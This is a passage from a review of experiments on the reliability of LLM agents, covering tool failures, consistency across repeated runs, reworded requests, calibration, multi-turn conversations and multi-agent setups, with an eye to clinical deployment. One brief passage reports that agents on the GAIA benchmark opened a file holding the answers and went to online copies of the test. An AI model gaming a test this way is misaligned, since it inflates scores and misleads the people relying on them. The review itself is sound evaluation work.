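| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Since the copies shared the same history, the change very likely caused most of the drop. GPT-5.5 did best partly because it kept calling several groups for the same request. Apart from the extra calls, this is harmless when looking up free slots, but with tools that book appointments, it could produce duplicate bookings if more than one group worked.

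Ye found that the two most capable models did better when told to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. Ye scored each agent by multiplying together the shares of its calls that went to the group of tools that worked after each change. An agent that sent half its calls to the right group after each of three changes would score 1/8, or about 0.13. The instruction raised GPT-5.5 from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini (0.25 to 0.32) barely improved, so the harness may have to switch tools for weaker models.

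Tool descriptions also had a large effect. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five for each request when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but about one when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

The broken tools in this experiment returned errors. If a laboratory tool started returning last week's results without an error, the failure would be harder to detect, because the agent would have no reason to try another tool.

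### Small models and large ones

Some clinics would rather run a small model on their own computers than send patient data to an outside company. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, tested whether such models can call tools reliably, using 1,980 test cases and 12 categories of error. The smaller models failed mainly at tool initialisation, the earliest stage of a call. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 succeeded in 96.6 percent of cases and took 7.3 seconds on ordinary hardware. The 32-billion-parameter version made no errors, matching GPT-4.1.

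The same 32-billion-parameter model used its tools correctly in only 82.7 percent of Soni's tasks, so its perfect score seems to depend on the test. It still ranked third, ahead of the 72-billion version at 79.0 percent and the 7-billion version at 65.3 percent. Past a certain size, a larger model from the same family may be no better at calling tools. A clinic would learn more by testing a few candidates on its own tools, including some requests that need no tool and some that ask for information the model can't have.

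## Experiments that repeat or disturb the same task

Researchers test an agent's reliability by running the same task several times, or by changing something that shouldn't affect the result, and counting how often the result changes anyway. Running a clinic's requests through an agent once shows which ones it can handle, but not whether it would handle them again tomorrow, or if the patient worded them differently, or if the booking server were slow.

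In the broadest experiment of this kind, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions with short, checkable answers, which an agent has to work out by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The second is the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that remained after an audit of its answer keys. The table shows how they tested each of their four dimensions of reliability.

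| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times with the same input | Whether the outcome, the actions and the cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Reworded each request five ways, made tools fail with probability 0.2, and changed names and formats in the tools | Accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
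| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Whether its confidence matched its results |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o read each run and look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund | How often the agent broke a rule, and how severely |

### Four successes in five runs

Suppose an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its runs. The variance of its results is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency, the score introduced earlier, is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

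1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

With four successes in five runs, *p* is 0.8 and the score is 0.6² = 0.36. Three successes give a score of 0.04, and five successes or five failures give a score of 1.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistency, because the failures already lower its accuracy score and because developers can reproduce them and look for the cause.

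An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Even the corrected score depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but five runs sometimes all have the same result, so its average score would be 0.2.

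The next table compares three models on the airline tasks. Its figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Every score except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
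| Same outcome | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.760 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Same order of actions | 0.613 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku completed a fifth of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed four fifths, but their outcome consistency differs by only 0.07. The outcome scores in the table exactly fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper's protocol. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had the same outcome every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. These differences are too small to rank the models. On GAIA, Princeton's *Benchmark* lists an agent with 12.9 percent accuracy that ties for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84.

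When agents repeat a task, the mix of actions they take varies less than the sequence. Suppose an agent makes the four lookups before ordering potassium, and in the next run swaps the first two. The mix is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible four, so the sequence scores 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues see the gap between the two scores as a limitation in how agents plan. That seems too strong, because harmless swaps like this one also lower the sequence score.

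They also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest this is because a larger model has more ways of solving a task to choose from.

### Why identical requests lead to different runs

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to those probabilities, so runs differ. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied.

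One cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. On the servers that run a model, the order of additions can change with how many other requests arrive at the same moment and how the chips schedule the work. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable. The rest of the run then continues from a different text.

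Fixing the rounding would remove only part of the variation between runs, which has other causes too. Users can't set the temperature of the reasoning models, so these ran with their default settings. The simulated airline customer is itself a language model and may phrase its answers differently each time, and the web pages that GAIA agents read can change.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) used simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input, so the tools themselves couldn't cause differences between runs. Six models, the newest from 2025, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 trajectories. Agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. All the runs used a temperature of 1, the usual default, so the experiment can't separate differences caused by random token sampling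 from those caused by numerical rounding.

The argument score is strict. If two runs book the same meeting for the same date and time but title it "Design Review" and "Design review meeting", the calls share two of their four distinct values and score 0.5. Combinations of model and task with high agreement on tools were correct 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent for those with low agreement. Agreement on arguments didn't predict success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

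That may be true of meeting titles and search terms, but it can't be assumed for patient numbers or doses. The grading method also partly creates the link between tool agreement and correctness, because the grader required particular tools and checked only key arguments.

Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" had an argument agreement of 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified ones. The models didn't differ significantly on this measure, so Yagubyan advises developers to clarify their instructions before they switch models. Yagubyan also recommends monitoring only the first two tool calls, because 60 percent of the differences between runs began there. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so there were few later calls where differences could begin. The advice may not apply to an agent that makes dozens of calls in a patient's chart.

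### Putting the request in other words

For the rewording test, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, agents kept between 66 and 100 percent of their normal accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept 77 percent, so its accuracy fell from 68.5 percent to about 53 percent. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 lost about 13 percent of its accuracy and GPT-5.5 lost none.

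They suggest that a misreading does less harm in the airline tasks because a customer's request can lead to only a few valid actions. In GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may start a completely different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

Some of the loss may come from the rewriting. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewritten version asks about Paris by name, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Rewriting can presumably drop information too, and the automatic filter removed only formatting debris and very short versions.

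Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, found a similar loss with different changes. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent when requests contained synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. A correction is harder to handle than a paraphrase because the agent has to work out which version now applies. Patients often correct themselves on the telephone, so a clinic should include requests with corrections in its tests.

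### Confidence that is right on average

If an agent's stated confidence showed which of its answers were likely to be wrong, staff could check those and leave the rest. The confidence would have to tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, as well as being accurate on average. If an agent gets 70 of 100 requests right and states 70 percent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't tell which 30 requests to check.

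Now suppose the agent states 95 percent confidence on the 70 requests it gets right and 90 percent on the 30 it gets wrong. It is badly overconfident, but staff who check everything below 95 percent will find every error. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. This agent has a perfect score of 1, while random guessing would score 0.5.

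Rabanser and colleagues score overall predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The agent that always says 70 percent gets 0.79, but the agent whose errors can all be identified from its ratings gets only 0.76. A clinic that wants to know which bookings to check should therefore look at discrimination separately.

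Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, setting aside the lowest-confidence runs helped most models no more than setting aside runs at random, though it worked modestly better than random for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

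Another limit is that the agent rated its confidence after it had finished, so a low rating could prompt someone to check a booking but couldn't stop the agent from making it.

### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy over 24 months but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

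How far reliability appears to lag accuracy depends partly on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 for overall reliability on the airline tasks, so later models could gain at most 0.30. GPT-5.5 achieved about 63 percent of that possible gain, compared with about 74 percent of the possible gain in accuracy. By this measure, reliability lagged only a little on the airline tasks, and the lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

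The researchers had to correct the GAIA results before publication, after finding that agents could open a file containing the answers and that some went straight to copies of the test on the web. They blocked access to both. Such leaks can inflate consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer will tend to get it right every time.

Safety improved more clearly. GPT-4o found a broken rule in about 64 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's airline runs and about 6 percent of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. GPT-5.5's safety score was 0.962, even with a broken rule in about one airline run in 16.

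Rabanser and colleagues argue that these measures are still needed because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They agree that the measures would be redundant for an agent that always succeeded, since it would also be perfectly consistent. But they say current models are far from that level, and they expect harder benchmarks to keep models from reaching perfect scores.

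The part about harder benchmarks matters little to a clinic, because a new test doesn't make its bookings more difficult. The objection also becomes stronger well before an agent is perfect. Outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36 for an agent with 80 percent accuracy, but it can't fall below 0.96 at 99 percent. The other dimensions provide a stronger reply, because an agent that is right 99 percent of the time under normal conditions may still do much worse when a request is oddly worded, and its rare errors may be severe.

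This experiment does not yet show whether the newest models follow the same pattern. Princeton had not tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the results also omit the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Whether agents cope with broken tools

Two of these experiments seem to disagree about tools that fail. In the Princeton results for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy when the researchers injected faults, and the remaining one kept 62 percent. On the airline tasks even Claude 3 Haiku lost nothing. Gupta, by contrast, reports losses of 7.5 to 10 percentage points and describes agents as especially fragile under faults. The two tests differ in several ways:

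| | Rabanser and colleagues | Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15, from 2024 to 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o |
| Calls on which the agent meets a fault | About 2.1% | About 17.5% |
| Share of faults that return bad or missing data instead of an error | 10% | 50% |
| Score | Accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without, capped at 1 | Loss of success in percentage points |

The 2.1 percent comes from the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published. Their software triggers a fault on 20 percent of calls but then retries the call itself, up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success. The agent meets the fault only if all three retries fail:

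0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

In a run of ten calls, an agent would meet at least one fault about 19 percent of the time. If it failed in a quarter of those runs, its accuracy would fall by only about 5 percent, to 0.95. An agent can therefore score near the ceiling even if it handles the faults that get through fairly poorly. Gupta's experiment passes every fault straight to the agent. ReAct, the simpler of the two agent designs, recovered from 38 of 47 faults and failed on the other fifth or so. The two experiments don't conflict on this point.

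This also helps to explain the Princeton researchers' finding, which they call counterintuitive, that agents tolerate technical failures better than rewording. Rewording affected every run in the rewording test, but most runs in the fault test may have contained no visible fault.

The losses in Gupta are also smaller than they sound. Each combination of model and agent design had 120 runs with faults and 120 without, so a loss of 7.5 points is nine runs and a loss of 10 points is twelve. Two thirds of those runs also used reworded requests. In a separate test of individual faults, agents succeeded 98.75 percent of the time with timeouts, 97.5 percent with partial results and 93.75 percent with rate limits, where a service refuses calls because it has received too many. With a mixture of faults they succeeded 96.25 percent of the time, so the mixture can have lowered success by at most 3.75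 points. The gap between timeouts and rate limits is four runs out of 80.

The kind of fault probably matters more than these small tests could show. When Lewandowska replaced 30 percent of tool results with faults in *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell from 84.5 to 68.9 percent. The model recovered from 65.8 percent of explicit errors such as timeouts, 52.1 percent of malformed or implausible results, and 43.5 percent of cases in which a tool had changed or disappeared. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so these rates are out of date, but their order makes sense because a damaged result is harder to notice than an error message.

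*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger and more recent test in which every task depends on handling such problems. Its 1,106 tasks involve unreliable tools, but each task has at least one route to the right answer. The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 45.3 percent. The table shows their results for each kind of problem.

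| Problem | Example | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | A number comes back with a unit attached or inside another field | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its description | 46.8% | 51.8% |
| Conflicting sources | Two tools give incomplete or inconsistent evidence | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | 45.7% | 35.8% |
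| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops an argument | 35.3% | 28.3% |

These are success rates rather than losses, so they can't be compared directly with the Princeton ratios. Execution failures were harder for agents here than explicit errors were in the other experiments, perhaps because retrying isn't always enough and the agent has to find another tool. Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent the new names when they renamed a tool's arguments, whereas Tian and colleagues left the old description in place, so the agent had to work out the change from the tool's behaviour. A hospital's agent would face much the same problem if a laboratory supplier updated its software without telling anyone.

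When Tian and colleagues gave struggling agents a hint about how to recover, the agents completed many of the tasks they had failed. In those cases, the agents could carry out the recovery but hadn't worked out that they needed it. Extra rounds of reflection and reasoning helped less. A hospital's harness could supply some such hints automatically, for example by flagging a laboratory result in an unexpected unit, but only if its programmers had foreseen the problem.

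## Experiments that keep the model and change its memory or its orchestration

Developers can improve an agent's results without changing its model, as Tian and colleagues showed with hints. They can also change what the harness keeps, repeats or discards, or divide the work between several conversations. Experiments that hold the model fixed can measure the effect of each of these changes if they make one at a time, but many make several at once.

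### Requests that arrive in pieces

A patient phoning a clinic rarely gives complete instructions at once. She asks to move her appointment, then mentions that she works mornings, then remembers that her insurance has changed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when instructions arrive in pieces like this. They took 600 instructions from existing tests in six areas, including programming, arithmetic and writing tool calls, and split each into pieces that together contained the same information. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, they also gave the model the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces at once as a list.

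The 15 models lost an average of 39 percent of their score when the pieces came one at a time. With the list they kept 95 percent of it, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Several strong models of the time did especially badly on the tool-calling tasks:

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 92.2% | 52.4% |
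| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |

The scoring favoured the longer conversations, because a run counted as a success as soon as any answer was correct. Even so, the longer conversations made models perform worse, mainly by making them less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times and compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs got 16 percent worse, while the gap between good and bad more than doubled. Models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then build on that answer. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction over just two turns was enough to cause the problem.

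In another variant, the user ended the conversation by restating every piece in a single message. GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6 percent. The same list with no conversation before it gave 90.9 percent, so the earlier conversation probably lowered the score by about 14 points. Repeating everything at every turn is more realistic, because a harness can't identify the last message in advance, but it raised GPT-4o's average to only 65.3 percent.

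Newer models still have the problem, though its size depends heavily on the test. Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) also let the user correct details and switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding it. The table shows GPT-5.5's results.

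| What changed during the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (complete request in one message) | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| The user added details twice | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| The user corrected details twice | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| The user switched tasks twice | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

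Except in search, adding details lowered GPT-5.5's scores by much less than 33 percent. But these conversations had only three turns, and most of the underlying tasks were different. The samples are also small. The programming test had 50 tasks, so the drop from 86 to 80 percent is three tasks. The 19-point drop in search looks serious, though I doubt its exact size because the model did better on the same tasks with all six changes.

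In arithmetic and database queries, switching tasks hurt performance more than adding or correcting details, partly because the model loses track of what the user now wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request, it was right 98 percent of the time after two added details but 82 percent after two switches. Restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65 to 75 percent, recovering two thirds of the drop from 80 percent. The researchers could take the correct restatement from their script, but a clinic's harness would have to work it out, perhaps by keeping a short form with fields for the visit, the acceptable times and the insurer.

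*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes a more general version, in which a second component rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before the main model sees them. This reduced the loss in several models. Even with a perfect restatement, GPT-5.5 still scored lower than it did with a single message, so the paper goes too far in attributing the whole problem to a misunderstanding between user and model.

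Retrieving documents doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models with several retrieval methods, and on average they did worse over several turns with every method.

Some of the measured decline has simpler causes, such as protocol errors and harder questions. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of tool use over several turns, the open model GPT-OSS did 16.2 points worse on follow-up requests. In 56.1 percent of its dialogues, it wrote an answer as plain text when it should have called the tool that closes a request, so part of the decline came from breaking the test's protocol. Follow-up questions can also be harder than first questions. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score from a model judge fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 for the second follow-up. A clinic should expect a similar fall, but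 measuring how much of it comes from the conversation would require asking the same questions in isolation.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's context also fills up with its own earlier work, including its mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether those mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. But by the 15th turn, Qwen3-32B, the best of the ordinary models in this experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

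The researchers scored each turn on its own, so that an earlier mistake carried forward in the total couldn't lower a later score. If the total should have been 40 but the model had written 38, and the next number was 5, then 43 counted as correct. They then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The model was less accurate when the history contained more errors.

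Even models of more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Prompting models to check their own answers helped only partly. Removing old turns from the context worked, and so did using models that reason at length before each answer. Qwen3's reasoning versions were equally accurate whether the history was clean or entirely wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring to earlier ones.

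Most leading agents now reason before they act, so this effect may be weaker in them than in the models of 2025. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took 2,973 finished conversations from Laban's kind of experiment, replaced all the model's replies before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average this small can hide large effects in both directions, because earlier replies may contain useful work as well as errors.

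To look for those effects, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because each conversation got about six attempts and a failed run may succeed on a second try by luck. The researchers checked for this with one small model, Qwen3-14B, and found that editing the history still helped more than running the conversation again. Removing the one bad reply therefore looks better than deleting everything an agent has written, but the researchers identified that reply only by trying each in turn and checking the result against a known answer.

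A wrong result can also cause later errors without making the model more careless. If an agent copies a potassium level of 4.1 from the wrong patient and correctly concludes from it that no replacement is needed, the second step contains no new mistake. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, errors specific to long tasks made up 52 percent of GPT-5.4's failures and 69 percent of Kimi K2.6's. The largest group consisted of sound steps that started from a wrong earlier result, and forgetting earlier information was less common. Reasoning harder at the later step wouldn't help, because that reasoning is already right. Somebody has to check the value before the agent passes it on, as Zhao's arithmetic experiments also suggested.

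A larger context window doesn't seem to be enough either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the context window was. When *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted extra text into a repetitive task, the models' running count suffered far more than their handling of the current item. Simple bookkeeping, such as counting the patients an agent has reviewed, is therefore safer to do in ordinary code in the harness, where extra text in the context doesn't affect the count.

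### Notes written after failures

Some harnesses save lessons from past failures and add them to the context of later tasks. *MedAgentBench v2* tests agents on a simulated health record. GPT-4.1 completed 91 percent of its tasks without such a memory and 98 percent with it, so the memory eliminated more than three quarters of the failures.

How useful this is to a hospital depends on what the notes contain. A note that magnesium orders need a dose in grams would help with any magnesium order in that hospital, while a note that the grader expects −1 when a patient has no result on file would help only with the test. If the notes come from failures on the same tasks used for scoring, or on close variants, part of the gain comes from familiarity with those tasks. A fairer experiment would use notes from one set of tasks and score the agent on other kinds of tasks, preferably with a different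 hospital's records.

Notes can also go out of date. In Ye's experiment, agents that had learned to use the working group of scheduling tools often did worse when that group stopped working. A saved note could carry the same outdated habit into every new conversation, so each note probably needs a date and someone responsible for removing it.

### One agent with eighty tasks

Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, compared one agent with several on batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts in an index of about 235,000, pulling details from hospital discharge notes, and calculating doses. Either one agent received the whole batch and could use all the tools, or an orchestrator gave each task to a separate worker with a single tool and then merged the answers. Four models ran ten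 batches of each size in both setups, and a program accepted only exact answers.

| | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, one agent | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Four models, orchestrator and workers | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, one agent | 96% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, orchestrator and workers | 96% | 91.4% |

On a batch of 80 tasks, the single agent got about 13 answers right and the orchestrated system about 52. Between batches of five and 80 tasks, the tokens used by GPT-4.1-mini's workers rose 16-fold, from 3,700 to 60,000, in proportion to the number of tasks. The single agent's token use rose 156-fold, from 25,000 to 3.9 million. One would expect a steep rise from replaying the history at every step, because both the number of steps and the length of the history grow with the batch. The orchestrated system took about three times as long as the single agent on five tasks, but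 roughly a third as long on 80.

These differences are large, and both arrangements used the same model. But the arrangements differed in at least three ways. Each worker had a fresh context, had only one tool to choose from, and belonged to a system with several agents. The experiment can't separate these effects, though the fresh context seems the most likely explanation. With five tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96 percent in both arrangements, so extra agents didn't improve its score until the shared context became long.

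A loop in ordinary code could have provided the missing comparison by starting a new conversation with the same agent for each task and collecting the answers, with no orchestrator. It might have beaten the orchestrated system. A worker that sees only its own task should do equally well whether the batch contains 5 tasks or 80, yet orchestrated accuracy still fell by 25 points across the four models. Much of that loss presumably occurred where the orchestrator handed out tasks or merged answers, and code can do both without mistakes when the tasks arrive as a list.

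The baseline is also unusually weak, since few developers would put 80 unrelated requests into a single conversation if they could avoid it. The models were old or small: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model with a context window of only about 4,000 tokens. Many of the large single-agent batches for Llama and Qwen failed early and returned no answer in the required format, so part of the decline may reflect runs that never finished. GPT-4.1-mini's drop from 96 to 33.9 percent is better evidence, but a current flagship model might handle 80 tasks much better.

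### When several agents help

The case for using several agents is stronger when the parts of a job are independent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving them the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions separately, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to help less, or to lower scores, once a single agent could already complete about 45 percent of the tasks.

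The equal budgets matter because a team that makes more calls may do better just by using more tokens. They also explain some of the harm, since every message between agents uses tokens that a single agent could use on the task.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure from the logs of failed runs and sorts them into three groups: poor design or instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the result. The second group can't occur with a single agent. But the logs include no matching single-agent runs, so we can't tell from them whether a single agent would have failed less often.

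Reviewing the potassium results of 40 patients is similar to the financial case, because no patient's result depends on another's. Working out why one patient's potassium keeps falling is more like the planning case. If one worker reads the medication list and another reads the kidney results, each might find nothing unusual and miss a cause that depends on both.

### A harness made for hospitals

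*MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026), the largest clinical experiment on the harness, tested eight agents, each working alone, on 342 tasks from three existing tests. PhysicianBench involves clinical work in a health record, HealthAdminBench covers paperwork such as insurance approvals in a web portal, and MedCTA requires analysing images and reports. Each agent attempted every task three times with the test's original harness and three times with MedHarness, which gathers evidence, tracks the state of the work, helps the agent recover from errors, and checks its permissions and the results of its actions. The model, instructions, tools and limits were the same with both harnesses.

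Task success rose in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and test. If the harness made no difference and each combination were an independent coin toss, 19 or more would rise only about 0.3 percent of the time. The combinations share tasks and models, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Some gains were large. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 0.252 to 0.481 on HealthAdminBench, and Kimi K2.7 Code rose from 0.020 to 0.150 on PhysicianBench.

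Success here means pass@3, which needs only one of three attempts to work. An agent that completes a task once in three runs gets 0.70 for it by Tang and Wang's formula, while its pass^3 would be 0.04. The results therefore show that the harness made more tasks possible, but not how dependably the agents complete them. (All 16 PhysicianBench scores are also whole numbers of tasks out of 100, which this formula would rarely produce, so the exact calculation is uncertain.)

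In the five combinations where success fell, the agents nevertheless completed a larger share of the subtasks:

| Agent and test | Task success, original harness | Task success, MedHarness | Subtasks, original harness | Subtasks, MedHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, HealthAdminBench | 0.267 | 0.105 | 0.543 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HealthAdminBench | 0.193 | 0.178 | 0.570 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.5, MedCTA | 0.710 | 0.687 | 0.534 | 0.556 |
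| Qwen3.7-Max, PhysicianBench | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.679 | 0.682 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, MedCTA | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.555 | 0.581 |

Four of these falls are of one to three tasks each and could easily be noise, but GPT-5.4's is much bigger. Completed tasks can fall while the partial score rises because a task is complete only when every part of it is done. Suppose an agent faces ten insurance requests with four parts each. If it completes three requests fully and one part of each of the others, it has done 19 of the 40 parts. If it then completes three parts of every request, it has done 30 parts but finished no requests. An insurer wouldn't approve any of the ten, but a developer who watched only the partial score would think the agent had improved.

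Tang and Wang also compared MedHarness with three general-purpose products, using GPT-5.5 on 20 tasks from each test. On the 20 PhysicianBench tasks, the success rate was 0.310 with the original harness, 0.720 with MedHarness, 0.430 with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, 0.280 with Claude Code and 0.250 with the OpenAI Agents SDK. On all 100 PhysicianBench tasks, however, MedHarness had raised GPT-5.5's success rate only from 0.380 to 0.450. That is a gain of 7 tasks out of 100, compared with 8.2 out of 20, so if both results came from the same runs, performance on the other 80 tasks must have got slightly worse. Either the sample was unrepresentative or results vary a great deal between runs, and both possibilities make the comparison with the other products weak.

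MedHarness adds many features at once, so its success doesn't show which of them a hospital should copy. Verifying preconditions and results is a plausible candidate, since the score for it rose in 23 of the 24 combinations. But Tang and Wang designed both the harness and that score, and a higher score doesn't necessarily make more tasks succeed.

The harness also matters for some of the newest models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. Claude Fable 5.1's scores dropped sharply at around five steps when it worked alone but declined more gradually inside Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra did better on long sequences inside OpenAI's Codex. In these coding tasks, an agent can run its program and see what happens, whereas it can't test a prescription that way.

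### An agent against its own model

Adding a harness doesn't always improve a model's answers. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-4 with OpenManus, an open-source agent that ran on the same model and could search the web, run code and edit files. In one test, the system had to question a simulated patient, request test results and reach a diagnosis.

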